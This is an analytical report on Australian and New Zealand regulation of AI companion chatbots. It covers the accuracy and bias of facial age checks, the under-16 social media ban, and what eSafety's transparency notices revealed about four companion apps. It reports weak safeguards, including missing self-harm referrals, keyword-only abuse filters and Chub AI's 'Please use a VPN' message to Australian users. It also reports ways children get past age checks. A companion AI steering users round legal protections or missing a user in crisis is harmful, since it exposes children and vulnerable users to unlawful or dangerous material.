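The average error of facial age estimation was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 years for those in the middle group and 3.01 years for those with the darkest skin. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged fairness using the four-fifths rule, a test from American employment law, and accepted a group's error if it was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average. The darkest group's error was 1.11 times the average, so the scheme found no significant evidence of systemic disparity.

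The average error in years is a poor guide to who gets blocked or let through, because a guess two years too high has the opposite effect from one two years too low. The team suggested examining wrong admissions and refusals by skin tone next. In the same volume, it noted more wrong admissions among people with darker skin and among those aged 16 to 20.

Skin tone is also a poor stand-in for ethnicity because, as Grother points out, many other physical traits related to ethnicity affect age estimates. The Guardian's analysis of the trial's data found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. In these groups, young people were more likely to pass as old enough, and older people were more likely to be turned away. A comparison by skin tone alone could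 easily miss this gap.

According to the main report, performance was broadly consistent for Indigenous Australians. In the volume on estimation, the team reported no statistically significant disadvantage, but a real difference could have gone undetected because the samples were small. The team considered them too small and called for further testing.

The team reported lower accuracy for some women and girls near the age limits but gave no figures. The average error fell from 3.2 years among children aged 10 to 12 to 2.2 years at 16 and 17, then rose to 3.7 years among people aged 21 to 30. The team described performance as improving with age, which is true only of the younger groups.

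### What the companies did with personal data

Most companies in the trial kept little user data. Face estimation systems usually deleted the image immediately, and some ran entirely on the user's phone, so the photo never left it. Verification companies mostly returned a yes or no and avoided storing documents for long.

A minority of estimation companies kept facial images to audit their accuracy, or kept numerical descriptions of faces that could in theory be traced back to a person. The Age Check Certification Scheme also found "concerning evidence" that some companies were collecting more data than they needed because they expected regulators to ask for it later. Some were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace how an individual had proved their age. The scheme blamed a lack of specific guidance.

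In March 2026, the federal privacy regulator published guidance on choosing and using age checks. Biometric Update reported in *Australian regulators roll out new age assurance guidance, enforceable industry codes* that the guidance followed a sharp rise in the number of checks. A separate Children's Online Privacy Code, still in draft in July 2026, would apply to social media, messaging and designated internet services, a category that includes most companion apps. In a submission on the draft, eSafety (2026) said it expected significant overlap with its own codes and committed to working with the privacy regulator to make the two schemes fit together.

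### Disputes over the trial's design and independence

John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board until he resigned in August 2025. He objected to a preliminary report and press release that the trial team had issued in June. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released*, Electronic Frontiers Australia complained of gaps and "technology friendly claims", and said the evidence contradicted some of those claims. It considered itself vindicated by the final report.

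The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, criticised the trial team for declining to say what its results meant for policy, even though the government had paid for the work to help it make policy. The team says that it was asked only whether the technology exists and works, and that elected politicians should decide when to require it.

The trial's independence is also open to question because the Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran it, makes its living auditing age-check companies. Its volume on estimation lists its audits or certification among the credentials of five companies, including Yoti and Luciditi, which both took part. A favourable verdict on the technology would tend to enlarge the market for audits.

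To guard against bias, the Age Assurance Technology Trial team set up an ethics committee and an impartiality panel. It also put a register of conflicts of interest on its website, where the list of *Publications* includes test data and advisory board minutes. In a *Progress update*, the team said it had considered comments from the department, eSafety and the privacy regulator. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, reviewed the evaluation proposal and praised it. His published statement predicts good results but does not endorse the results that followed.

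The team published the 73% pass rate for 15-year-olds in its own tables, which is evidence against the claim that it hid bad results. The criticism of its headlines is harder to rebut, because "effectively" overstates how well face estimation works at an age limit of 16 unless the service adds a wide buffer and a second check.

The sample also deserves some caution. Companies volunteered for the trial, and the estimation tests concentrated on products close to or already on the market. The 28,514 face tests came mostly from the schools, so the systems must have assessed many faces repeatedly. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they match a calculation that treats every test as a separate person.

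### What the error rates mean for 100,000 sign-ups

Suppose that 100,000 people sign up for a companion app and 10,000 of them are minors. A check that passes 5% of minors admits 500 of them. If it also rejects 8% of adults, it sends 7,200 of the 90,000 adults to a second check. The company could truthfully report either that 99.4% of the people it admitted were adults or that it admitted one in 20 minors.

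The first check holds back 9,500 minors and 7,200 adults. Because 43% of them are adults, the company can hardly refuse them all. If they all took a document check with the error rates of the trial's best verification systems, and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 220 adults would still be locked out. Another 280 minors would get in, bringing the total number of minors admitted to 780. In practice, some minors and adults would give up before the second check, so fewer minors would get in and more adults would be lost.

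A company can admit fewer minors by raising the estimated age required to pass, but more adults then fail the check. The next table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical system whose errors follow a bell curve around the true age. Its average error is 2.4 years, the same as in the trial for people aged 18 to 20.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds admitted | 17-year-olds admitted | 19-year-olds held back | 25-year-olds held back |
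|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 37% | 1% |
| 21 | 2% | 9% | 75% | 9% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 1% | 95% | 37% |

If half of the 10,000 minors were 15 and half were 17, a pass mark of 18 would admit about 2,600 of them and a pass mark of 21 about 570. The higher pass mark would mainly inconvenience young adults, since three-quarters of 19-year-olds would need another check. Real systems may admit more minors than the table shows, because those in the trial tended to overestimate teenagers' ages.

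A more accurate system wrongly admits fewer minors and wrongly refuses fewer adults. Yoti's own tests estimated 99.3% of people aged 13 to 17 to be under 21, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. With a pass mark of 21, the system would wrongly admit about 70 of 10,000 minors with a similar mix of ages.

### Which checks suit a companion app

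The codes accept documents, face scans and credit cards. eSafety's guidance in *Codes and Standards* (2025) also lists digital identity wallets, a parent's confirmation, a signal from another company that has already checked the user, and artificial intelligence that estimates age from "relevant data inputs". The last item seems broad enough to include prediction from behaviour, although the codes' definition of age assurance names only verification and estimation.

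Neither a clause in the terms banning children nor a typed date of birth is acceptable on its own, because both depend entirely on children being honest about their age.

eSafety sets no minimum accuracy. Providers choose their own acceptable error rates in light of the risk, and have to record their test results and offer an appeal to people whom the check gets wrong. This flexibility lets a small app avoid buying the most expensive system. It also leaves the pass mark to a company that loses money whenever an adult abandons a second check. For an app that sells erotic role-play, a pass mark of 18 would be hard to defend on the trial's figures, but nothing in the guidance rules it out by number.

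Privacy matters more in age checks for AI companions than in those for liquor shops or games, because people tell companions about their sexual fantasies, relationships and thoughts of suicide. If a company stores a passport scan beside those conversations, a leak could badly hurt the user, and fear of one may deter adults from using a lawful service. According to eSafety, the codes don't require government identification or any sharing of user data with the government. Under the codes, providers must also consider whether a check's effect on privacy is proportionate to its purpose.

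Some of the accepted methods are poorly suited to AI companions. Relying on a parent's confirmation would require a 19-year-old to discuss an erotic chatbot with a parent. Predicting age from behaviour avoids documents, but if it uses conversations, the company has to analyse intimate messages for a purpose the user may not expect. The Age Check Certification Scheme had a related concern that, on services with accounts, continuous monitoring for signs of age can turn into profiling.

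A more private method is to estimate age on the user's own phone, pass only users whose estimated age is well above 18, and send doubtful cases to a separate company for a document check. That company would return only a yes or no and delete the document, and the companion provider would never learn the user's name. The trial team found that this kind of separation helped confine personal data to the age check. It protects users only if neither company keeps an identifier that could later be used to link their records.

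Even this arrangement would admit some 16- and 17-year-olds, who are the hardest minors to tell from adults using face estimation. To protect them too, a provider has to control what the chatbot produces after the check.

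## The minimum age for social media and its limits for chatbots

Australia's social media minimum age, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires social networks to stop children under 16 from having accounts, whereas companion apps that check ages under the codes usually do so to keep minors away from particular material. The minimum age does not cover most AI companions, because its definition of a covered service depends on people interacting with each other.

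### Which services the minimum age covers

Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) sets four conditions for an "age-restricted social media platform":

- its sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is to enable online social interaction between two or more end-users
- it lets end-users link to or interact with some or all of the others
- it lets end-users post material
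- it meets any further conditions that the minister sets in rules.

Sharing material for social purposes counts as social interaction, but business dealings do not. The test disregards advertising, so a network cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its real purpose is to sell ads. The first condition is the obstacle for chatbots, because someone talking to a chatbot is one end-user and, on any natural reading, the model is not a second.

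The communications minister can make rules that add services to the minimum age requirement or exclude them from it. The current minister, Anika Wells, made the first exclusions in July 2025. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety (Age‑Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025) exclude services whose sole or primary purpose is messaging, email or calls, playing online games with others, sharing information about products, professional networking, education, or health. They also exclude services with a significant purpose of connecting schools with families, or health providers with patients. AI companions are not on the list. Before adding a service that does not meet the four conditions, the minister must take advice from eSafety and be satisfied that the step is reasonably necessary to minimise harm to under-16s.

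In March 2026 Wells used the fourth condition to narrow the definition. To be covered, a platform must now also recommend material based on a user's account, or offer logged-in users an endless feed, visible likes or disappearing posts, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules*. Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi (2026) note in *Social media minimum age restrictions* that a feature counts even if it is off by default. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) as "no longer in force" from 12 August 2026. Australian amending instruments normally lapse once they have changed the main rules, so the narrower definition probably still applies.

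eSafety considers ten platforms to be age-restricted, and the March change did not alter its list: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick.

### Reasonable steps and limits on data

A platform that meets the definition must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, including accounts opened before the duty began. The Act does not specify those steps. eSafety publishes guidelines, but they are not law. Children and parents face no penalty. A child can still watch videos or read posts without logging in.

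Parliament attached unusually strict privacy rules to this duty. A platform may not collect government-issued identification, or use a government-accredited digital identity service, unless it also offers a reasonable alternative. It may use information collected for an age check only to determine age, unless the person consents to another use or one of a few exceptions in privacy law applies. Consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific, unambiguous and easy to withdraw. The platform must destroy the information after using it for the permitted purposes. The minister can also ban platforms from collecting particular kinds of information.

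These rules don't protect users of companion apps, because they cover only information that social networks collect to enforce the minimum age. A companion app that checks ages under the codes must consider privacy and obey general privacy law, but the ban on requiring a passport with no alternative does not apply to it. The stricter rules would arguably be more useful for companion apps, because people tell their companions private things.

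### Three ways to offer a companion

Wren, the invented companion app used earlier to illustrate the codes, fails the definition's first condition because it is a standalone app that offers each user a private conversation with a character. The nearest thing to an official view is eSafety's description of the codes as complementary to the minimum age, which "will apply only to age-restricted social media platforms". A 13-year-old may therefore have an account with a companion app that meets the codes, but Instagram must refuse her one. The minister could try to add companion apps by rule, but a company could challenge that by pointing to the stated object of this part of the Act, which is to reduce harm from "certain kinds of social media platforms".

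Suppose Wren adds a feed where users publish their characters, post extracts from their chats, follow each other and collect likes. It then clearly meets every condition except perhaps the first. Whether social interaction has become a significant purpose depends on how much the feed matters to the product, and the Act sets no threshold. Gascoyne and colleagues report that eSafety regards Roblox, which involves a great deal of social contact, as outside the minimum age because it is primarily a gaming service. This offers limited guidance because it relies on the exclusion for games, and companion apps have no exclusion of their own. The provider of an app presented mainly as mental health support might claim the exclusion for health services. For other companion apps, a significant social purpose would be enough, even if private chat remained the main attraction.

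If Wren did fall within the definition, a 15-year-old would lose her whole account, including the private chat. The company could make her eligible for an account again by deleting the feed, but she would then have only the chatbot to talk to. A regulator worried about emotional dependence would see little improvement in that.

If a chatbot inside a covered social network works only for logged-in users, under-16s lose it along with their accounts. The law does not apply to a version that works without an account, or to one that the company offers as a separate app with no social features. It also does not apply to a chatbot inside a messaging app, since the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* confirms that under-16s keep their access to messaging. eSafety's list names whole platforms and does not treat their chatbots separately. Users aged 16 and 17 keep both the account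 and the chatbot, as do younger children whom the network fails to detect, so the codes' rules on companion features still matter for them.

### Accounts removed and children still online

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts soon after the law took effect. By late June 2026 the total had passed 5 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). That is more than two accounts for each of Australia's nearly 2 million children aged 10 to 15. Some children use several platforms, and the total may also include dormant accounts, duplicates and the accounts of people wrongly judged to be under 16.

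GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026) reports that Meta, by its own count, had blocked 1,536,000 accounts by 30 November, 1,059,000 on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook. In August the company had put the figure at just over 750,000. The increase may mean that Meta became better at finding children, or that children kept opening new accounts. Smalley's *Under pressure from Australia* (2026) reports that the company says it has improved its detection and made it harder for under-16s to register again. Wells responded that there were "still far too many kids on social media".

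Surveys of children are a better guide than counts of accounts. eSafety surveyed children aged 10 to 15 shortly before and after the law began, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports the results. The share with an account on at least one age-restricted platform fell from 52.4% in November and December 2025 to 42.1% in March and April 2026. The share who had used at least one in the previous four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Some of that use was lawful browsing while logged out, and some was through a relative's or friend's account. Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said that a platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

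Other figures sound worse, partly because they measure different things. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites government research in which seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. In *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*, the independent MP Sophie Scamps describes the same share as a proportion of children who had accounts before the ban, which is easier to reconcile with the 42.1%. ABC News also cites a study in the British Medical Journal in which 85% of a group aged 12 to 17 still used restricted platforms, but that group includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law does not restrict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reports that usage data published in August showed a fall of one percentage point in teenagers' use of TikTok.

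The measures show that a sizeable minority of children lost accounts in the first months, but far fewer stopped using the platforms. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and warns that three months of data cannot show the lasting effects.

### What eSafety found, and what it has yet to do

By March 2026 eSafety had sent 23 compulsory information notices to the ten platforms, and it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Gascoyne and colleagues summarise four problems that eSafety reported in its first compliance update. Some platforms invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check and raise their stated age. Some let children repeat the same check after failing it. Parents struggled to find how to report underage accounts. Relying on the age users typed at sign-up was not enough.

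Allowing repeated attempts can make a face estimation check much easier to pass. In the national trial, face estimation judged 38% of 13-year-olds to be 16 or over. If each attempt were independent, a 13-year-old allowed three tries would get through about 76% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the same face tends to get similar estimates, but a child can change the lighting or, as young people described to Scamps, draw on a beard.

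eSafety aimed to make some enforcement decisions by the middle of 2026. On 27 May the Commissioner told the Senate that she had not yet decided whether the platforms were taking reasonable steps. In October Wells said that eSafety was preparing a Federal Court case over all five services, though it had not filed one. In early December Smalley still described the matter as an investigation. Part of the delay comes from the law's design. The presence of a 14-year-old on TikTok does not prove a breach, so eSafety needs evidence of what the company did to prevent it.

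On 29 June 2026, the government introduced a bill to strengthen enforcement and make that evidence easier to get. Under the 2024 Act, eSafety could demand information about compliance from the platforms. The bill also lets it demand documents, including board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). It extends the power to third parties such as app stores and age-check companies, whose records could be used to check a platform's account. It also doubles the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million.

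The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October it had almost certainly become law. That month, Wells spoke of the Commissioner already using her new powers, and eSafety's guidance gave the maximum penalty as A$109.2 million. That figure makes sense only if the penalty had already doubled. The rest of the increase is probably due to indexation, since Australian law sets fines in units whose dollar value rises with inflation.

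*Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), by the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, attacks the third-party powers as a licence for "regulatory fishing expeditions". It also predicts that higher fines will lead platforms to shut out lawful users as a precaution. The second objection has some force, because a platform loses only one customer by turning away a 17-year-old but now risks more than A$100 million if it admits too many 15-year-olds. The bill did not extend the minimum age to companion apps.

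### The High Court challenges

The High Court, Australia's highest court, may overturn or change the minimum age. On 3 and 4 November 2026 all seven of its judges heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both rely on the freedom of political communication, which the court has found to be implied in the constitution and which laws may restrict only within limits. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also argues that it should not be grouped with the other platforms. Wells defended the law as protecting a child's right to be free from harm. As of early December the judges had not ruled.

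If the government lost, the ruling could affect any future age limit on AI companions, but it would not directly affect the chatbot codes, which rest on a different part of the Online Safety Act. A companion company would have a weaker argument than Reddit because its users are not debating politics with each other, but it could argue that teenagers also use chatbots to learn about public affairs.

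### Does the age limit push children towards chatbots?

Critics of the ban often predict that children who lose social media will go somewhere worse. A Senate committee raised this concern two weeks before the law took effect, in the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, and recommended a six-month delay. It cited Telegram and gaming platforms such as Roblox but did not mention chatbots, and it had no data on movement between services. Children could plausibly turn to AI companions, which are always available and can be used without friends, but this is still conjecture.

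Existing surveys cannot show whether the ban led children to take up AI companions. eSafety surveyed children's chatbot use in February and March 2026, after the ban had begun, and there was no earlier round for comparison. Companion use was almost equal among children aged 13 to 15 and those aged 16 and 17. A large shift to companions among the younger group, which the ban covers, might have produced a difference. But eSafety asked whether children had ever used a companion, so the results combine those who started before the ban with those who started after it.

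The effect could also be too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds using age-restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points, or roughly 80,000 children. If a quarter of them had turned to companion apps, companion use in the age group would have risen by about one point. In a sample of 803, the size of eSafety's follow-up, an estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But many more children may have cut back on social media without leaving it, and some may have filled the time with chatbots.

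Chatbot use was growing regardless of the ban, so a before-and-after comparison would not be enough to isolate the ban's effect, even with a large sample. A better study would compare 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the ban affects, with 16- and 17-year-olds, whom it does not. Suppose companion use rose from 6% to 10% in the younger group and from 7% to 9% in the older one. The older group's two-point rise would be the estimate of the general trend, and the younger group's extra two points would be the estimated effect of the ban. The chatbot codes that arrived in March 2026 apply to everyone under 18, so they should have affected both groups in broadly similar ways. The comparison would fail if use would have risen faster in the younger group even without the ban, so researchers would need several rounds of data from before December 2025 to compare the groups' earlier trends.

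Researchers could check the answer in two other ways. They could follow children through their sixteenth birthday and see whether companion use drops once the children can lawfully open social media accounts, although a habit formed at 15 may continue after the ban no longer applies. They could also compare Australian children with children of the same age in New Zealand, which had no such ban when Australia's began. Phone records would be better than questionnaires in either case, since children may conceal companion use.

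The ban could reduce some chatbot use, because a child who loses an Instagram account also loses access to any chatbot that requires it. A study that counted only companion apps would miss this reduction and any move to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### New Zealand's bill names companions

New Zealand's government introduced its own minimum-age bill on 24 August 2026. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *What the Online Safety Bill means for digital platforms* (2026) explains that the bill would ban under-16s from having accounts with two categories of service. The first is platforms where users exchange content and which have features such as recommendation feeds, endless scrolling or likes. The second is AI companion services designed primarily to simulate a social, emotional or personal relationship with a user. The second category doesn't require users to interact with each other, so a standalone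 app like Wren would fall within the bill.

| | Australia's minimum age | Australia's age-restricted codes | New Zealand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a chatbot in | Being part of a service for social interaction between users | Ability to generate restricted material | Being designed primarily to simulate a relationship |
| Age limit | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| What a younger user loses | The account | Access to the restricted material | The account |
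| Standalone general assistant | Outside | Inside, unless the risk is immaterial | Outside |

A 15-year-old could lawfully use a well-filtered Wren in Australia but could not have an account in New Zealand. The New Zealand bill is more permissive on accounts for a 17-year-old, because its ban ends at 16 and a separate duty covers older teenagers. Operators would have to assess the risks to all users under 18 every year, including risks from their design and business model, and a senior manager would have to confirm that the assessment is accurate. Knowingly confirming a false assessment would be a crime.

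The maximum penalty is NZ$40 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever is greater. Courts could also order payment services and advertising networks to stop dealing with a platform, or order internet providers and app stores to block it. These orders would be especially useful against small overseas companies that offer AI companions, which may have no local office or assets.

MinterEllisonRuddWatts expects disputes over which chatbots count as companions, since the bill excludes general-purpose chatbots. It also warns of the same evasion seen in Australia, where users have given false ages or hidden their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). When the bill was introduced, two parties in the governing coalition opposed it, while the opposition Labour Party supported it in principle but wanted changes. The bill's prospects therefore depended heavily on the general election in November.

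### Should companions have a flat age limit?

The best argument for a flat age limit is that it avoids having to judge conversations. It would address emotional pressure, which the codes do not cover, without anyone having to define it, and would give companies much less commercial reason to make their characters appeal to children. Supporters can also argue that waiting for firm evidence of harm exposes children to possible harm in the meantime. A limit is feasible for some companies. Character.AI has removed its chat function for under-18s, and Chub AI has withdrawn from Australia, as eSafety reports, although no law set a minimum age for either.

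Children who already lack company would lose the most from a minimum age for AI companions. In eSafety's survey, companion use was unusually common among children with a diagnosed mental health condition and among sexually diverse teenagers. Scamps made a similar point about social media, saying that LGBTQIA+, Indigenous, remote and disabled young people often find support there that they lack nearby.

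Unlike an AI companion, a social network connects isolated teenagers with other people, which weakens the analogy between the two. Confiding in a chatbot may help some teenagers prepare to tell a friend or a doctor, but it may make others feel they don't need to tell anyone. The high rates of use among vulnerable children are consistent with both effects, so both sides can cite them. The survey did not measure whether these children end up with more or less human support after using a companion, which is the evidence needed to settle the question.

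Opponents also argue that a ban could leave children who get around it less protected. The Senate committee worried that platforms would stop offering teenage accounts with protective settings, and Scamps observed that a child who lies about her age gets the product designed for adults. With a companion app, that could mean erotic role-play and no filters. The first months of the social media ban suggest that many children would try to get around a limit on companions. Such a limit might still work better than the social media ban, because fewer children use companions and those who do have no circle of friends on the app to draw them back. But a child attached to a particular character has a strong reason to return, and cutting her off overnight could itself be harmful. Any limit would need a transition period and other sources of support for these children.

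Many witnesses to the Senate inquiry preferred that services be made safer for everyone. The Australian Human Rights Commission argued that age checks should not be the default method, and that content filters, crisis tools and a duty of care could protect children with less intrusion on their privacy and freedom. This approach would also help vulnerable adults, but it requires a regulator to establish that a chatbot is safe enough, which is much harder than checking whether a 13-year-old can open an account.

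The most awkward objection for Australia is that a limit like New Zealand's would miss most children who use chatbots socially, because they do so on general assistants. It might also send children from companions to assistants, which can play a friend on request. Extending the limit to assistants would close that gap, but it would also stop children from using them for help with homework.

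## What four companion companies had to disclose

eSafety can send a company a transparency notice, which forces it to disclose what it does to protect children. It sent notices to four AI companion companies in October 2025 and published a summary of their answers in March 2026. Whether children need an age limit on AI companions or better filters inside them depends partly on what the companies already do.

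### How a transparency notice works

In a notice, eSafety asks how far a company meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the communications minister sets. Broadly, a provider should take reasonable steps to keep its service safe, limit access to harmful material, run a complaints system and cooperate with eSafety. Two Expectations concern generative AI, according to eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026), which includes a staff briefing for a meeting with Character.AI. Providers should consider users' safety when designing and maintaining AI features, and act in advance to limit the use of those features for unlawful or harmful material.

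These Expectations are not binding, but if a company falls short of them, eSafety can publish a statement saying so. eSafety hopes the publicity will "incentivise and improve safety standards" (*Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance*, 2025). However, a company that refuses to answer a notice can face a civil penalty.

eSafety has three ways to ask for information, which differ in how often a company must report and what happens if it refuses:

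- A non-periodic notice requires a single report.
- A periodic notice requires several reports over six to 24 months.
- An information request gives the company 30 days to answer, but a refusal leads only to a public statement of non-compliance.

The companion companies received non-periodic notices, and eSafety sets the deadline in each one. The first notices allowed 28 days, according to Public Spectrum, and Twitter had five weeks to answer one in 2023.

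eSafety cannot ask about whatever it likes. X Corp, which owns the social network X, challenged a March 2024 notice about terrorist material. The tribunal that reviews government decisions found that the Commissioner may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations, according to eSafety. A question about how a chatbot avoids giving self-harm instructions clearly passes that test. A question about how much money a company makes from lonely teenagers would be harder to justify.

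It is unclear whether the maximum penalty applies per day or per contravention. When eSafety announced the companion notices, it warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 per day. Its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which includes briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, gives the same amount as the maximum per contravention. The messaging company Telegram answered one notice 160 days late. At A$825,000 a day, the maximum penalty would have been A$132 million, but eSafety issued an infringement notice, a fine that a company can pay to avoid court, for A$957,780. Telegram did not pay and went to court, arguing that eSafety had sent the notice to the wrong company. It later dropped the case.

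### The X Corp case

On 22 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter a list of 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later. X Corp replied by the deadline of 29 March but left some questions blank and answered others only in part. eSafety pointed out the gaps, and X Corp sent a supplementary answer on 5 May.

eSafety issued X Corp with an infringement notice for A$610,500. This is exactly A$16,500 for each of the 37 days between the deadline and the supplementary answer, so eSafety does seem to have charged by the day, at about a fiftieth of the rate in its later publicity. X Corp refused to pay and argued that a notice addressed to Twitter did not bind the merged company. It lost in the Federal Court in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, as eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* recounts.

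X Corp then admitted that its answers had been incomplete and agreed to pay a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's legal costs. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, the judge, Wheelahan (2026), approved both amounts on 21 May 2026. He accepted the parties' agreement that the maximum penalty for the whole contravention was A$687,500, even though it had lasted more than five weeks. He held that a penalty near the maximum was appropriate so that a large corporation would not treat it as "simply a cost of doing business".

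The court upheld the power to compel answers, and a company cannot escape a notice by merging. But the court did not have to decide how complete an answer must be. The Act requires a company to answer only to the extent that it is "capable", and Wheelahan observed that this qualification might have led to extensive argument if X Corp had not settled. A small companion company that never measured how often its filters fail could truthfully reply that it does not know.

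The penalty came three years after X Corp failed to answer the questions. Fighting the fine cost the company another A$139,500, plus its own lawyers' fees. For a company of that size, the delay may have been worth the money.

### Why eSafety chose these four companies

eSafety had chosen generative AI as a theme for its notices in 2025–26. By its meeting with Character.AI in September 2025, it had already sent the company a draft notice with a list of likely questions. The final notices went out on 16 October to Character Technologies (Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research (Chai) and Chub AI. They covered the companies' practices from 1 July to 30 September 2025. Character.AI was the largest in Australia, with a reported 160,000 or so monthly users.

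eSafety sent no notices to providers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more children use for company. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the focus was on companion tools and that no industry code would cover ChatGPT until March 2026. The timing of the code is a weak reason, because the main code for companion apps took effect on the same day, and eSafety can send a notice without relying on a code. eSafety later gave the more practical reason that four recipients is about the right number for one round, since more would delay its review of the answers.

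eSafety asked mostly about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography, including sexual role-play. It also asked whether the apps detected distress and reminded users how long they had been chatting. For the September meeting, its staff had prepared a broader question about how Character.AI tracks emotional dependence and unhealthy relationships, but the published findings have no section on dependence.

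### What the companies reported

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, compares the companies' answers. Many of the figures are percentages of the AI models that each company used, since one app may use different models for text, images, voice and moderation.

| | Character.AI | Nomi | Chai | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Stated age or app store rating | Stated age or app store rating | Stated age or app store rating | Stated age or app store rating |
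| Action against users found to be under age | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension |
| Filtering of prompts | All models | Child abuse: 67% of models; self-harm and pornography: 50% | 33% of models; none on 22%; a partner checked another 11% | Child abuse: 56% of models, by keyword; self-harm and pornography: none |
| Filtering of outputs | All relevant models | Some models; the published figures conflict | All relevant models that Chai hosted, but not one that a partner hosted | None |
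| Detection of known child abuse images | Yes, on uploaded images | None | Users could not upload images | Yes, on some models |
| Reports of child abuse material to authorities | Known images, but not new material in prompts | None stated | None stated | Yes, for images |
| Response to self-harm in prompts | Pop-up | Mostly left to the chat model | A separate model replied | None |
| Referral to help | Yes | No | No, according to eSafety | No |
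| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Underlying models | 33% own, 52% commercial fine-tuned, 15% community | 17% own, 67% commercial, 17% community | 44% own, 22% commercial, 33% commercial fine-tuned | All community |

A commercial model comes from another company, sometimes already fine-tuned (trained further for a particular style or task). A community model is one that hobbyists or other outsiders have fine-tuned and shared. Chub AI had done further fine-tuning on 56% of its community models.

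None of the companies reliably knew which users were children, so their separate settings for minors offered little protection. Character.AI had a version for under-18s with stricter filters and fewer characters, but a 14-year-old could avoid it by entering an earlier birth year. App store ratings did not help much either, because Apple's age restrictions worked only if a parent had switched on parental controls.

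Chub AI said it had blocked all explicit companions in Australia from July 2025. Australians who searched for some of them saw a message that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN".

### Child abuse material

Services find known child abuse images by comparing each upload with a database of digital fingerprints, called hashes. Character.AI used PhotoDNA, a common tool of this kind. The method does not work on newly generated images or on text, so a companion company also needs software that detects new abusive material. Chub AI checked prompts for such material against a list of banned words and phrases, which a user can often avoid by rewording a request.

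Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit using the service to generate child abuse material. The company suspended accounts for seven days after repeated attempts, a penalty eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material. Character.AI banned or suspended users when its model produced new abuse material in response to their requests, but not when the company detected only an attempt.

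Neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported child abuse material to the police or to the American clearing house for such reports. According to eSafety, the standard on unlawful material, which had been in force since December 2024, requires companion providers to report such material. The companies may therefore have disclosed a breach of a binding rule while answering questions about non-binding Expectations.

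### Self-harm and distress

Character.AI directed users to support when a prompt contained a word from its list of suicide and self-harm terms. In its version for under-18s, software also checked the model's replies. A word list catches direct statements but may miss indirect ones, such as a teenager writing that everyone would be better off without her.

Chai switched to another model when it detected an intention to self-harm. It told eSafety that this model provided "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help. eSafety does not explain the discrepancy, but the replies may have been sympathetic without including a helpline.

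Nomi argued that it does not need a separate distress detector because a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. Nomi gave no measurements to support this. Language models are good at reading tone, so the claim could be true of many conversations, but the same model has to play the user's romantic partner and notice a crisis, and if it misjudges the situation, nothing else intervenes.

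eSafety asked all four companies about sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral and could reveal that a conversation is turning dark. None used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", because its software instead tries to identify what the user wants from the conversation. Chai has a point. A murder mystery is full of negative sentiment, and a calm message about a suicide plan may contain none. eSafety replies that suitable models can interpret context and coded language, but a model that does this well is already close to the intent detection that Chai prefers. The more useful question is how often either method misses a child in danger, and neither side supplies a number.

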